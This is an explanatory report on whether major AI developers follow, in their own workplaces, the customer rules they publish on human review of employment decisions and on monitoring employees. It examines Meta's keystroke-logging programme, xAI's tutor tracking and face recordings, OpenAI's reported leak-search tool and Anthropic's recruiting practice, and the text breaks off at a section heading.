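# Do AI developers follow in their own workplaces the AI rules they recommend to others?

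## What AI developers ask of others, and how their own conduct can be checked

AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT (OpenAI) and Claude (Anthropic). Seven large American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. They publish a lot of guidance on how others should use AI, including when a person should check a machine's decision, which kinds of surveillance are unacceptable, how much to disclose, and how closely to supervise AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input). These companies are also employers that hire and dismiss people, run office networks, pay contractors and use their own models for work. Do they follow, in their own workplaces, the rules they recommend to others?

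Whether AI developers follow their own rules matters beyond their own staff, because these companies help write the rules for other workplaces. An employer that builds staff software on an OpenAI model has to accept OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which forbid "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" and list employment among those areas. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* contains a similar ban. The developers also press their views on the public and on governments. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (September 2026), an Associated Press story carried by Global News, described the two companies warning that their own systems could endanger humanity while seeking to shape the controls on them. The reporters asked what the companies had to gain.

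AI developers also use their own tools. Business Report's *How AI giants are putting their own bots to work*, a summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes OpenAI using its tools for onboarding and billing problems, Google for validating invoices, and Anthropic for marketing and event logistics. These firms act as "customer zero," trying products themselves before outsiders get them. They should therefore be among the first to notice if a rule about human review is too slow or too expensive to follow, and their response is evidence of whether they follow the rules they recommend.

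### Four kinds of public position

A usage policy is a developer's rules for customers who use its models. If an AI recommends dismissing a worker, for instance, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation to review it before the employer acts on it. This version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, an entry in a policy tracker. Customers who break the rules risk a warning, slower service or the loss of their account.

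The policies constrain the developers themselves much less. Anthropic's policy applies to "anyone who submits inputs" to its products. Read literally, that includes an Anthropic manager who asks Claude to rank the team, but the people who enforce the policy also work for Anthropic. Developers can also grant exceptions. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions by contract for some government customers, and OpenAI makes case-by-case exceptions for approved partners. Developers can also rewrite their policies whenever they like, and OpenAI's changelog has fourteen entries since February 2021.

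Policy proposals go to governments and bind nobody. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April 2026, includes a proposal to give workers formal input into how AI is used at work. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI presented the list as a starting point for discussion and expressly not as final recommendations. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reported that some critics saw the ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Even if OpenAI was sincere, it would owe its own staff nothing under the proposal until a legislature acted.

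A voluntary commitment is a promise about its own conduct that a company makes to a government, and through it to the public, without being legally required to. In 2023, leading developers promised the White House that they would have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous faults, a practice known as red-teaming. Those promises outlasted the Biden administration's executive order on AI and still stand. But Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that such commitments carry no penalty for noncompliance, and that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor these ones. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects more harshly that the laboratories define safety, judge whether they have met their own standard and then interpret the result. It concedes that several of them have delayed or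 restricted releases after internal evaluations, so the promises may not be empty.

Safety frameworks come closest to rules that a developer writes for itself. They set out how the company will test and limit models that could cause severe harm, and they are written primarily for its own staff, though regulators and the public also read them. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as both an internal guidebook and a model for industry-wide standards. How firmly a framework binds the company depends on its detailed terms. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 framework included the line "we may adjust our requirements", which would apply if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

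The law has recently made part of this stricter. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework, written to satisfy SB 53 and other regulation, and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. An accusation that the company ignored "its safety framework" should therefore specify which document.

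### The consistency test

A consistency test checks whether a company follows its own public rule in a comparable situation at work, and whether any difference between the situations justifies an exception. It has four steps.

1. State the public rule exactly, with its addressee, scope, exceptions and date.
2. Find the comparable situation inside the company.
3. Look for a difference between the two situations that matters, given the reason for the rule.
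4. Record the result as match, partial match, mismatch or unknown.

Larkfield, an invented developer, tells customers that a qualified person must review any AI recommendation to dismiss a worker before the dismissal takes effect, and that the worker must be told AI played a part. Larkfield employs 600 people in customer support. Every quarter, a model uses their chat logs to score each employee out of 100, and the personnel software sends a termination notice to anyone who scores below 40.

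Checking a developer's conduct starts with the exact wording of the rule, because the wording decides more cases than one would expect. Anthropic's earlier *Usage policy update* limited the company's human-review requirement to outputs that consumers see and excluded dealings between businesses. If Larkfield's rule had been worded that way, the firm could have argued that the rule did not cover a score visible only to its own personnel department. Anthropic's current text closes that gap by listing the discipline, suspension and termination of workers. A critic who applied the current text to a dismissal made under the earlier one would be accusing the company of breaking a rule that did not yet exist.

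A comparable situation is easy to find at Larkfield, because the decision is the same one the rule covers and the person affected loses the same thing. The comparison would be weak if the firm had used the scores only to choose who gets extra training.

Most of the disagreement arises at the third step, over excuses. Larkfield might argue that it built the model and understands its errors better than any customer could. That may lower the error rate, but the rule exists to protect workers from the errors that remain, and Larkfield's workers face those too. It might say that staff agreed to scoring in their contracts, but the rule has no exception for consent. Or it might show that the "score" is a plain count of missed shifts, with no judgement by a model, and this excuse could succeed. Anthropic's actual policy, for example, exempts the application of a fixed rule or formula where the model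 exercises no judgement about the individual. One way to test any such excuse is to imagine a customer offering it. If Larkfield would still suspend the customer's account, the excuse does not justify Larkfield's own conduct either.

On the facts so far, the result is a mismatch. It would be a partial match if a manager with the full file reviewed every notice and regularly withdrew some, but nobody told the worker about the model, because Larkfield would then have kept half its rule. If a manager signed each letter but no outsider knew what the manager saw or how long the signing took, the result would be "unknown". That would count neither for nor against Larkfield, because a manager could sign with or without a careful review.

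### Three charges that are easy to confuse

Larkfield is accused of breaking its own rule. How serious that is depends on the kind of rule. A firm that departs from its safety framework has gone back on a statement about its own conduct. If a firm instead does something its usage policy forbids customers to do, it has arguably broken no promise, though it has treated its own staff as less deserving of protection than other employers' staff. Exceptions in the rule also matter. If OpenAI loosened a safeguard after a rival's reckless release, it would be doing what its 2025 framework said it might do.

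Policy proposals are the hardest case. A company might urge governments to give workers a say over AI while giving its own workers none. It could reply that it favours a law for everybody and sees no reason to go first, just as a person can vote for higher taxes without voluntarily paying extra. That reply is strong when going first would let competitors take the market, but much weaker when the measure is a staff committee, which costs little and which no competitor could exploit.

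A different complaint is that a company imposes a rule on its staff that it never recommended to anyone else. Suppose Larkfield searches employees' bags for storage drives but has never told customers anything about bag searches. A critic could object that the searches are heavy-handed or even unlawful, but not that they are inconsistent with Larkfield's advice to others.

If a company that makes AI writing tools has its lawyers draft by hand, the irony will attract press coverage. But the company contradicts its own advice only if it has told others that lawyers should use the tools. Otherwise, the practice is at most weak evidence about how far the company trusts its product for legal drafting.

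### Which evidence counts for how much

The evidence about practices inside these companies is uneven. The ranking below is based on how confidently an outsider can attribute each piece of evidence to the company and hold the company to it.

| Rank | Kind of evidence | What it can establish | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published policy | The exact rule | Records intentions, which staff may or may not carry out |
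| 2 | Answer to an outside survey | The company's position on a question someone else chose | Careful drafters look good; companies that decline drop out |
| 3 | Company self-report | Practice, as the company tells it | The company picks the topic, the measure and the moment |
| 4 | Leaked document | Instructions or practice the company did not mean to show | Often a fragment, and usually about a quarrel |
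| 5 | Single anonymous source | A lead worth following | Readers cannot check motive, access or memory |

Ranking the evidence by how close it is to actual practice would give a rather different order. A genuine internal memo telling Larkfield's managers to let the scores stand would reveal more about its dismissals than any page on its website. A finding of mismatch therefore usually relies on a published rule and some lower-ranking evidence of conduct, and it can be no firmer than the weaker of the two. A second, independent source strengthens the finding a lot, as does a reply from the company, particularly when the company confirms the facts and disputes only what they mean.

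Leaks tend to be about conflict, because people pass documents to reporters when they are angry or alarmed, and hardly anyone leaks a memo showing that a review took place on schedule. Several leaks about one practice can show that it happens, but they provide very little evidence of how often.

Wang and colleagues avoided that problem by leaving out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had published about itself by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. But a company could score zero either because it did nothing or because it did a lot without disclosing it, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that security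 is a legitimate reason not to disclose. The scoring is a fair measure of openness, but many of those zeros should be treated as "unknown" when judging what companies actually did.

So a company that publishes little loses points when a scorer requires published proof, but it is also harder to accuse of breaking promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* faults xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. A developer that had made no such commitment could have done the same without breaking a promise. A company's long list of documented lapses may therefore partly reflect how much it has put in writing.

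### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose Summer 2026 edition appeared in July, asks the same questions about nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and the French developer Mistral. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk testing to governance. They also sent out a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

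Seven outside reviewers then gave letter grades. Each graded the domains nearest their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed. Anthropic finished first with a C+, and xAI was one of three companies that failed. Readers could easily overrate the precision of these grades, since OpenAI's 2.28 points appear as a C in the results table and as a C+ in the text beside it.

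The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a party to the debate. It campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and its president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune in 2025 that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. Another gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but such reviewers can still hold settled views. One of the seven, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, calls the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment the institute published with the results.

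None of this makes the underlying evidence wrong. The Index reproduces the survey answers in full, so a reader can set the grades aside and use the companies' own words. Those answers still need care, because the Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot verify individual claims, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. Candour can also count against a company. OpenAI alone disclosed how its outside testing relates to internal use of a model, and it drew criticism because the testing finished only after a period of broad use by staff.

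The Index has large gaps on workplace questions. Three of its indicators deal with whistleblowing and one with how companies monitor and control models during internal use, but none deals with hiring, the monitoring of employees or the treatment of contract workers. The Index also omits Microsoft and Amazon. Wang and colleagues scored both at 60% or better, but on evidence that is now almost two years old, and their 16 companies did not include xAI.

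## Monitoring of employees' computers and messages

Employee monitoring means collecting data on what workers do, write or look at, for any purpose. This includes recording keystrokes to train an AI model, even if no manager sees the recordings. Meta recorded employees' keystrokes for this purpose in 2026, and its programme is the best documented among the developers compared here. xAI has tracked the working time of people who train its chatbot and asked employees to record their faces. OpenAI has reportedly searched staff messages for the sources of leaks. All three companies publish rules on how customers may treat other people's data.

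### The rules for customers

Anthropic has one of the strictest rules on monitoring. Its current usage policy forbids tracking a person's location, biometrics (bodily data such as face or voice), online activities, communications or associations "without that person's consent". The ban covers both live monitoring and analysis of older data. It does not cover tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account or an app users have opted into, and it allows for aggregated or anonymised analysis.

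The clause neither mentions nor exempts employers, so a firm that used Claude to follow individual employees' messages would need their agreement. The policy does not define agreement. This matters a lot at work, because a line in an employment contract is a sort of agreement, even though someone who needs the job can hardly refuse it. Anthropic's guidance on AI agents, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, is vaguer still. It rules out monitoring people's online activities "without notification or consent", which could mean either that an employer must both tell staff and get their consent, or that telling them is enough.

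OpenAI forbids customers from monitoring or profiling people's "private or sensitive information without their authorization". It also bans classifying people by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, and explicitly bans inferring their emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Anthropic bans emotion recognition in any setting, with the same two exceptions. A call centre that scored its employees' voices for cheerfulness would break both companies' rules.

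OpenAI's workplace clause is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than it looks, because it overlaps with European law. *Complying with the EU AI Act’s prohibited practices requirements*, an OpenAI help page for customers, lists inferring emotions at work among the practices that the law prohibits, with the same exceptions as the clause. But OpenAI applies the clause to customers everywhere, including where the practice is legal.

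Google's December 2024 prohibited-use policy bars tracking or monitoring people without their consent, which is close to Anthropic's position. Meta and xAI have asked for much less. The acceptable use policy for Meta's Llama 4 models, released in 2025, lets customers collect private information about individuals if they have obtained the legal right to do so. xAI's January 2025 policy likewise treats violating someone's privacy as one example of breaking the law. If the law lets an employer log every keystroke, neither policy adds further conditions.

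All of these policies govern the use of the developer's own products, so a keystroke logger that does not run on Claude cannot break Anthropic's usage policy, however intrusive it is. For most workplace monitoring, the comparison must therefore use the reason for the rule, which is that people should have some control over who watches them and what happens to the data.

### Surveillance by a state and by an employer

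The best-known dispute over AI and surveillance concerns governments. According to ConductAtlas, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security on 27 February 2026, after the company refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic makes some exceptions for government customers but chose not to make one here. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the ruling still stood, although a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional. OpenAI's principles for national security work also prohibit using its tools for mass domestic surveillance.

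Refusing to help a government watch its citizens does not by itself oblige a company to leave its own staff unmonitored. A state can arrest people, and hardly anyone can opt out of living under one. Mass surveillance also covers people who have no dealings with whoever is watching them, and it can frighten them out of political activity. An employer monitors people who signed a contract and can resign, and it does so mostly during paid hours and on machines it bought.

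Employees are in some ways more exposed than people under government surveillance, because a manager who dislikes what the software shows can dismiss someone without going to a judge. American law also does little to limit the collection of employees' data. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, that "federally, there is no limit on worker surveillance". These are reasons to protect employees, but they do not make Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon a promise about its own employees' computers. The rule that covers employers is the general ban on tracking individuals without consent, which applies to anyone.

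### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began installing software called the Model Capability Initiative on its US employees' work computers. It logged keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements and occasionally took screenshots. The software ran only on work-related apps and websites, but these numbered more than 200, according to *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (Ticong, 2026). It could also capture emails and direct messages that colleagues outside the United States sent to US employees.

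Meta wanted the data for AI agents that can use a computer as an office worker does. Its models still had trouble with simple tasks such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. A model can learn from a snapshot of a screen paired with the click that followed, and the staff of a large company produce such pairs all day. Meta told employees in a memo seen by Reuters that they could help "simply by doing their daily work". In another memo, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and people direct and review them. Meta was about to lay off a tenth of its workforce, and some employees feared that they were training their replacements.

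Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance, and that safeguards protected "sensitive content", though he did not explain which content that was. *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reports much the same assurance from the company. Bosworth also told staff that Meta would keep the data "tightly controlled". *Meta’s Program That Spies on Every Employee’s Computer Just Blew Up* (Landymore) later contrasted this assurance with what happened.

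Employees could not opt out on their work laptops. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quoted Bosworth telling staff, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop", from screenshots of internal discussions. (Its columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor.) Asked about personal data on Gmail, Bosworth confirmed that the tool could run there and suggested not checking personal email on a work computer. He also said that the project had completed a privacy review, and when an employee asked what kind, he replied "the usual kind?".

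Meta did not use the monitoring software on its staff in Europe because EU privacy law does not permit this kind of surveillance, as *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* (Carolan, 2026) explains. American employees therefore had less protection than European colleagues doing the same work. However, the programme could still capture messages that European staff sent to the United States.

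Opposition became visible on 12 May, when employees put up flyers in at least five US offices, according to *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026). The flyers called the software an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and urged staff to sign a petition, The Next Web (2026) reported. The flyers also cited the National Labor Relations Act, the federal law that protects workers who organise to improve their working conditions.

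Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, defended the programme at a company meeting. According to leaked audio described in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, he told employees that models learn from watching "really smart people do things", and that Meta's staff were on average significantly more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce the data. That may be a good reason to prefer employees' data, but it does not explain why employees could not refuse.

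By early June the petition had more than 1,500 signatures, and Meta made some concessions. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reported, from a memo seen by the BBC, that staff could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. They could apply for one if they handled sensitive content, worried about bandwidth at home or worked in the field with limited access to power (the software had been draining batteries). heise online's *After protests* added that the software would summarise activity instead of recording the exact words typed and that, according to Meta, only a few engineers had access to the raw data.

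A pause button protects private information only when employees can anticipate that it will appear. They can pause monitoring before booking a medical appointment, but the button is not much help when a colleague unexpectedly sends a message about a divorce.

The programme stopped soon afterwards because of a security failure. On 18 June Meta discovered that employees without authorisation could access data from MCI. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president who oversees AI research, said that staff dealt with the problem within four hours, but the first fix failed. On 22 June an engineer issued an internal security notice, seen by WIRED, that the data had been open to anyone inside the company. The notice referred to employee data across 45,000 tables in Meta's data store. The data included full prompts to AI systems, transcriptions, private conversations and "people and performance data".

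Meta halted the programme that day, and Stan (2026), in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, gives the same date. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* reports that Meta told WIRED before it told its own employees. Meta's spokesman, Tracy Clayton, said that the company had designed the programme carefully with privacy safeguards and had "no indication at this time" that any employee had improperly accessed the data. But Bosworth admitted in a post to staff that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review, within two months of his assurance that the review was complete. His post is about as strong as evidence of this kind gets, because it is a senior executive's admission to the people affected.

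The words "performance data" do not prove that Meta broke its promise about performance reviews. Managers write reviews on their computers, and a tool that records their screens will capture those reviews whether or not anyone wants them. But the list does show that a company's promise about how it will use data does not limit what it collects. Once the tables were open, an employee's colleagues could have read material that Meta had promised never to use against that employee.

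Bosworth gave a fuller account in an interview filmed in late June, reported in The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*. He said a researcher working with a processed version of the data had put it "in a place it wasn't supposed to go", and there had been no outside breach. He also gave a technical reason for the wider opt-outs, saying that the programme was gathering too many similar examples and that a model gains more from varied ones. By his account, Meta had added an "infinite pause" a couple of weeks after the launch. This is hard to reconcile with the June memo, which came about six weeks after the launch and allowed pauses of 30 minutes at a time. Meta may have loosened the limit again before the shutdown, but the press reports from early June describe only the shorter pause.

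By mid-September the petition had passed 1,800 signatures and the programme was still off. Meta described it as suspended, not cancelled, and indicated that taking part would be optional if it came back, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Kasriel had earlier said that Meta must be confident in its data protection controls before restarting it. The company has not explained what it did with the data it had already collected, or whether any of it went into a model. No later change was publicly known by early December.

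### Hubstaff and Project Skippy at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, employs "tutors" to train its chatbot Grok by writing, labelling and judging material. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had ordered tutors to install Hubstaff, a commercial program that employers use to track working time and the websites and applications that staff have open. xAI told the tutors that it wanted a clearer view of their daily work. This is the oldest kind of employee monitoring, a check on whether people are working, and Meta had promised that its own programme would not be used that way.

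xAI at first told tutors without a company laptop to install Hubstaff on their personal computers. After Business Insider questioned the company, xAI told those who had requested a company laptop that they could wait until it arrived. The change mattered to these tutors because a personal computer may hold family photographs, bank details and other people's files, and it stays in the home after work. The timing suggests that outside attention prompted the change. xAI could have offered this option from the start, since it only required a laptop.

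Ownership of the device also matters under other developers' rules. Anthropic's policy forbids customers to install tools that monitor a device "without authorization of the system owner". An employer can authorise monitoring on a laptop it owns, but monitoring a tutor's own computer requires the tutor's permission, which an order from the employer does not adequately replace.

In the same month, Business Insider described Project Skippy, in which xAI had asked more than 200 employees to record videos of their faces during conversations. The company wanted Grok to learn how faces move and what expressions mean. Participants had to sign a consent form that gave xAI permanent access to the recordings. Some employees were uneasy about how their faces might be used and declined. xAI told staff it would not use the videos to create digital versions of employees.

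Skippy collected far more personal material than Hubstaff did, because people can't change their faces the way they can change a password. But it handled consent better, since xAI asked first and staff could refuse, although they may not have felt free to refuse their employer. The permanent licence is the weakest part of the arrangement, because employees who leave xAI or change their minds have no obvious way to take their recordings back.

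Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's rule on inferring emotions at work binds xAI, and it is unclear whether Skippy would have broken either. The recordings were meant to teach a model about faces in general, and no report suggests that xAI used them to judge the mood of the people in them. OpenAI's rule would probably not cover this, because it concerns inferences about individuals in a workplace. Anthropic's might, because it also forbids customers to build emotion recognition systems.

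### OpenAI's search for leakers

In February 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was using a special version of ChatGPT to look for employees who talk to journalists. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, security staff give the text to the model. It searches the company's Slack messages, emails and documents for the published information and suggests people who could have seen it there.

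This account comes from one anonymous source, and OpenAI is not known to have confirmed it, so any judgement of the company depends on whether the account is true. There is no known case in which the tool caught anyone.

If the account is right, the purpose is to investigate leaks, which is ordinary for a company. An investigator with a search box and a list of who opened which file could do the same job, but more slowly. Because searching with the model takes less work, a company that once searched messages only after a serious leak could now do so after every unwelcome article. Each search would cover everyone, including the great majority who had leaked nothing.

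The tool could also point to the wrong person. Suppose a news story quotes a plan that had been posted in a channel with 300 members. The model can narrow the search to those 300, even if only one of them talked to the reporter. It might then rank them by how closely their messages resemble the article, but the person at the top could easily be whoever wrote most about the plan, perhaps because it was their project, rather than the leaker. If such a suggestion led to a dismissal, OpenAI's rule on human review of employment decisions would apply. Whistleblower protection might also apply if the leaker had been exposing wrongdoing.

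OpenAI's rule about "private or sensitive information" does not settle whether such searches are acceptable. A work message about a launch date is confidential, but the information belongs to the company and is hardly private to the employee who wrote it. A message to a colleague about depression is private wherever the employee typed it, and a tool that reads all of Slack will read it. The employee may have authorised this by accepting the company's computer policy, but no public account of the tool shows what OpenAI tells its staff.

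### The employers' defence

Employers have a better case for monitoring than the anger at Meta might suggest. They own the computers and are responsible for what happens on them. They have to stop intruders, protect customers' data and be able to reconstruct incidents. Meta made a similar argument when the protests began, telling staff that their activity on company machines had been monitored in some capacity for years, according to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*.

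AI developers can also argue that their secrets are unusually valuable. The weights of a leading model fit on portable storage devices, and a thief who copied them would have much of what the developer spent its money on. American trade-secret law also requires a company to take reasonable steps to protect its secrets, so an employer that never looked for leaks could weaken its position in court. Outside critics also want stricter security, and the White House commitments include protecting model weights. It would be odd to demand that OpenAI prevent insiders from stealing a model while objecting to any monitoring of them.

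This defence is strongest for security monitoring and for records of what a machine does, such as which programs run on it and which files leave it. It is weaker for recording everything on the screen, because an employer that owns a laptop does not own the tax return an employee opens on it. One Meta worker wrote in an internal comment, which Reuters quoted, that they had accessed "both personal tax and medical information" on a work computer, "as have many thousands of employees". Bosworth's advice to keep personal email off the machine is reasonable, but it does not protect the people at the other end of a conversation, who may not know that a colleague's computer is recording.

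The security argument also does little to justify monitoring for training, because Meta would not be negligent for failing to record its employees' clicks in the way a bank would be for failing to monitor its network. Zuckerberg's comparison with contractors implied that Meta could have got the data from them, though at lower quality. Bosworth's later remark about variety suggests that, if a model learns little from the thousandth similar example, a smaller group of volunteers from many different jobs might have served nearly as well as a compulsory programme for most of the US workforce. If the volunteers were too alike, Meta might have had to recruit some groups deliberately or pay them. It appears to have made the programme compulsory first and discovered the variety problem afterwards.

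To its credit, Meta told employees, at least in outline, what it was doing before journalists forced it to, and it stated a purpose. Covert collection would have been much worse. Meta also shut down the whole programme on the day the exposure became widely known inside the company, even though this somewhat set back a project its leaders had defended in public.

### The consistency test applied

The four cases differ in ways that a single word such as "surveillance" hides.

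| Case | Purpose | Notice | Choice | Scope | Protection of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: Model Capability Initiative | Training data | Yes, by internal memo | None at first; pauses and wider exemptions by June | Keystrokes, clicks, mouse movements and screen content on over 200 apps and sites | Failed: open to staff across the company |
| xAI: Hubstaff | Productivity | Yes | No opt-out known; some tutors could wait for a company laptop | Working time, websites and applications | Unknown |
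| xAI: Project Skippy | Training data | Yes, with a consent form | Staff could decline | Video of faces in conversation | Unknown; xAI keeps access permanently |
| OpenAI: search for leakers (one anonymous source) | Security | Unknown | None known | Slack, email and documents | Unknown |

Meta's programme does not clearly conflict with what Meta asks of its customers. The Llama policy requires a legal right to the data, and Meta probably had one for its American employees' data. Its right to the messages from Europe is less certain, since privacy lawyers warned that collecting them could clash with the EU's data protection law. Meta did worse on its promises to its own staff. Bosworth's admission confirms that it did not protect the data as promised. Whether Meta kept its promise to use the data only for training is unknown, because the company has not explained what happened to the data.

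A customer of Anthropic that used Claude to run the same programme would probably have broken Anthropic's main policy, which asks for consent and exempts tracking that people "have agreed to". Employees could not refuse during the first weeks, so nothing they did then could count as consent in any ordinary sense. The customer might have cited the phrase "notification or consent" in the guidance on agents to argue that a memo was enough, but that argument would probably have failed under the main policy. If MCI returns as an optional programme, it will come much closer to meeting the main policy's stricter standard, provided that managers do not keep lists of who declined.

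In its policy for customers, xAI asks them to obey the law, which gives little basis for judging the company's own monitoring. Nothing in the reports shows that either Hubstaff or Skippy was illegal. Critics can fairly call the order to use personal computers intrusive, but it does not contradict the policy. Meta and xAI, which had the most intrusive documented practices, had also asked less of their customers than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

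OpenAI's rule is strict enough to test, but whether the company followed it is still unknown. The account of the tool lacks the most important facts, including what employees knew and who could run a search. The tool was reported months before the current policy took effect, but OpenAI's changelog lists no change to the privacy clauses in the latest revision, so the earlier wording was probably similar.

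There is much less evidence about the other four companies. The Platformer columnist saw automated systems at an Amazon warehouse that told workers what to pick and monitored their pace. This is fairly intense productivity monitoring, but one visit cannot establish what Amazon tells those workers or does with the records. Anthropic and Google, which set strict rules for customers, have faced no comparable exposure of how they monitor their own office staff, and neither has Microsoft. They may collect less data than Meta, or have fewer employees angry enough to send screenshots to a reporter than Meta had during its mass layoffs, or both.

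## AI in hiring and performance reviews

Employers use AI models to find job candidates, sort applications, and write and score performance reviews. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all require a person to be involved in these decisions, but they disagree about what that person has to do and whether the candidate should know about the AI. Anthropic has also published an account of how it uses Claude in its own recruiting, so readers can compare its practice with its rule. For current employees, the issue is often how much they use AI themselves, because some employers now judge them on it.

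### The rules for employment decisions

Anthropic has the most detailed rule. Its list of high-risk employment uses includes "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates", as well as hiring, promotion, pay, working hours and performance evaluation. Before an employer acts on Claude's recommendation in these areas, someone with the training or experience to evaluate it must "meaningfully review" it, and that person remains responsible for the result. The employer must also tell the candidate that it used AI, but doesn't have to name Claude.

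Anthropic waives human review for a few decisions that only benefit the person concerned, such as paying an insurance claim. Employment decisions are not exempt, so an employer may not let Claude advance a candidate to an interview without human review. This makes sense because interview slots are limited, and giving one to an applicant usually means denying it to another.

The policy exempts "internal drafting, research, summarization, or analysis" that is not itself the final recommendation. An employer could have Claude summarise 400 applications, and the rule would not apply. It would apply if the employer added a line to the prompt asking Claude to score each application and the recruiter read only the top 30.

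OpenAI's policy now bans automating "high-stakes actions" or "other steps that materially affect" a person's consequential interests without human review. The October 2025 version referred to "high-stakes decisions". The new wording makes it harder for an employer to argue that its software only filtered applications and made no decisions. But the policy does not define human review, so a recruiter who clicks "approve all" could claim to have reviewed the applications. It also does not require employers to tell candidates about the AI.

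Google forbids automated decisions with "a material detrimental impact on individual rights without human supervision", and gives employment as an example. Supervision may not require a person to review each decision. A manager who only checks a screening tool's overall rejection rate every month is supervising it in some sense. Google also does not require disclosure to candidates, and it reserves the right to make exceptions where the public benefit outweighs the harm.

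Meta has asked for even less. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* bans "discrimination or other unlawful or harmful conduct in the provision of employment", and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has the same clause. Neither the Llama 3 policy nor that clause requires human review or disclosure. An employer could let Llama reject applicants by itself if the rejections were lawful, did not discriminate and were not otherwise "harmful", which Meta does not define.

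The Llama policies may not reflect what Meta asks of all its customers today. In 2026 it opened the Meta Model API, whose terms incorporate a separate acceptable use policy, according to ConductAtlas. Meta is also much stricter about the data on its platforms than about its Llama models. A clause reproduced by ConductAtlas forbids outside developers from using that data "to make eligibility determinations about people", including for employment, with no exception for human review.

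### Claude in Anthropic's recruiting

Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (last updated 10 July 2025) covers how applicants may use AI and how the company uses it.

| Stage | Anthropic's stated use of Claude | Applicants' use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing (finding people to approach) | Creates job descriptions; identifies candidates to source | No rule |
| Application and screening | Drafts and refines messages to candidates | May refine a first draft they wrote themselves |
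| Take-home assessment | None listed | Not allowed unless Anthropic permits it for that task |
| Interview | Develops questions; transcribes interviews | May prepare with AI; no help in a live interview unless Anthropic permits it |
| Decision | None; Anthropic does not "let Claude make hiring decisions" | No rule |

Anthropic also uses Claude to analyse hiring metrics, which could bear on any of the stages.

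Most of these tasks would fall outside the rule Anthropic now sets for customers. A job description is about a post, not a particular person. A transcript records what someone said, and the interviewer still judges it, though a bad transcript could mislead an interviewer who relies on it. If Claude drafts a rejection letter after a recruiter has turned someone down, it is helping to carry out a decision a person has already made, which the policy exempts.

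The list does not mention sorting or ranking applications, but that does not mean Anthropic rules them out. It could have Claude rank applications by apparent fit, have recruiters work down from the top, and still say truthfully that Claude makes no hiring decisions. The guidance is also compatible with people reading every application in full. It is the company's own account, and Anthropic said it would review the guidance regularly as AI improved, so the practice may have changed since July 2025.

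### Does choosing whom to contact decide anything?

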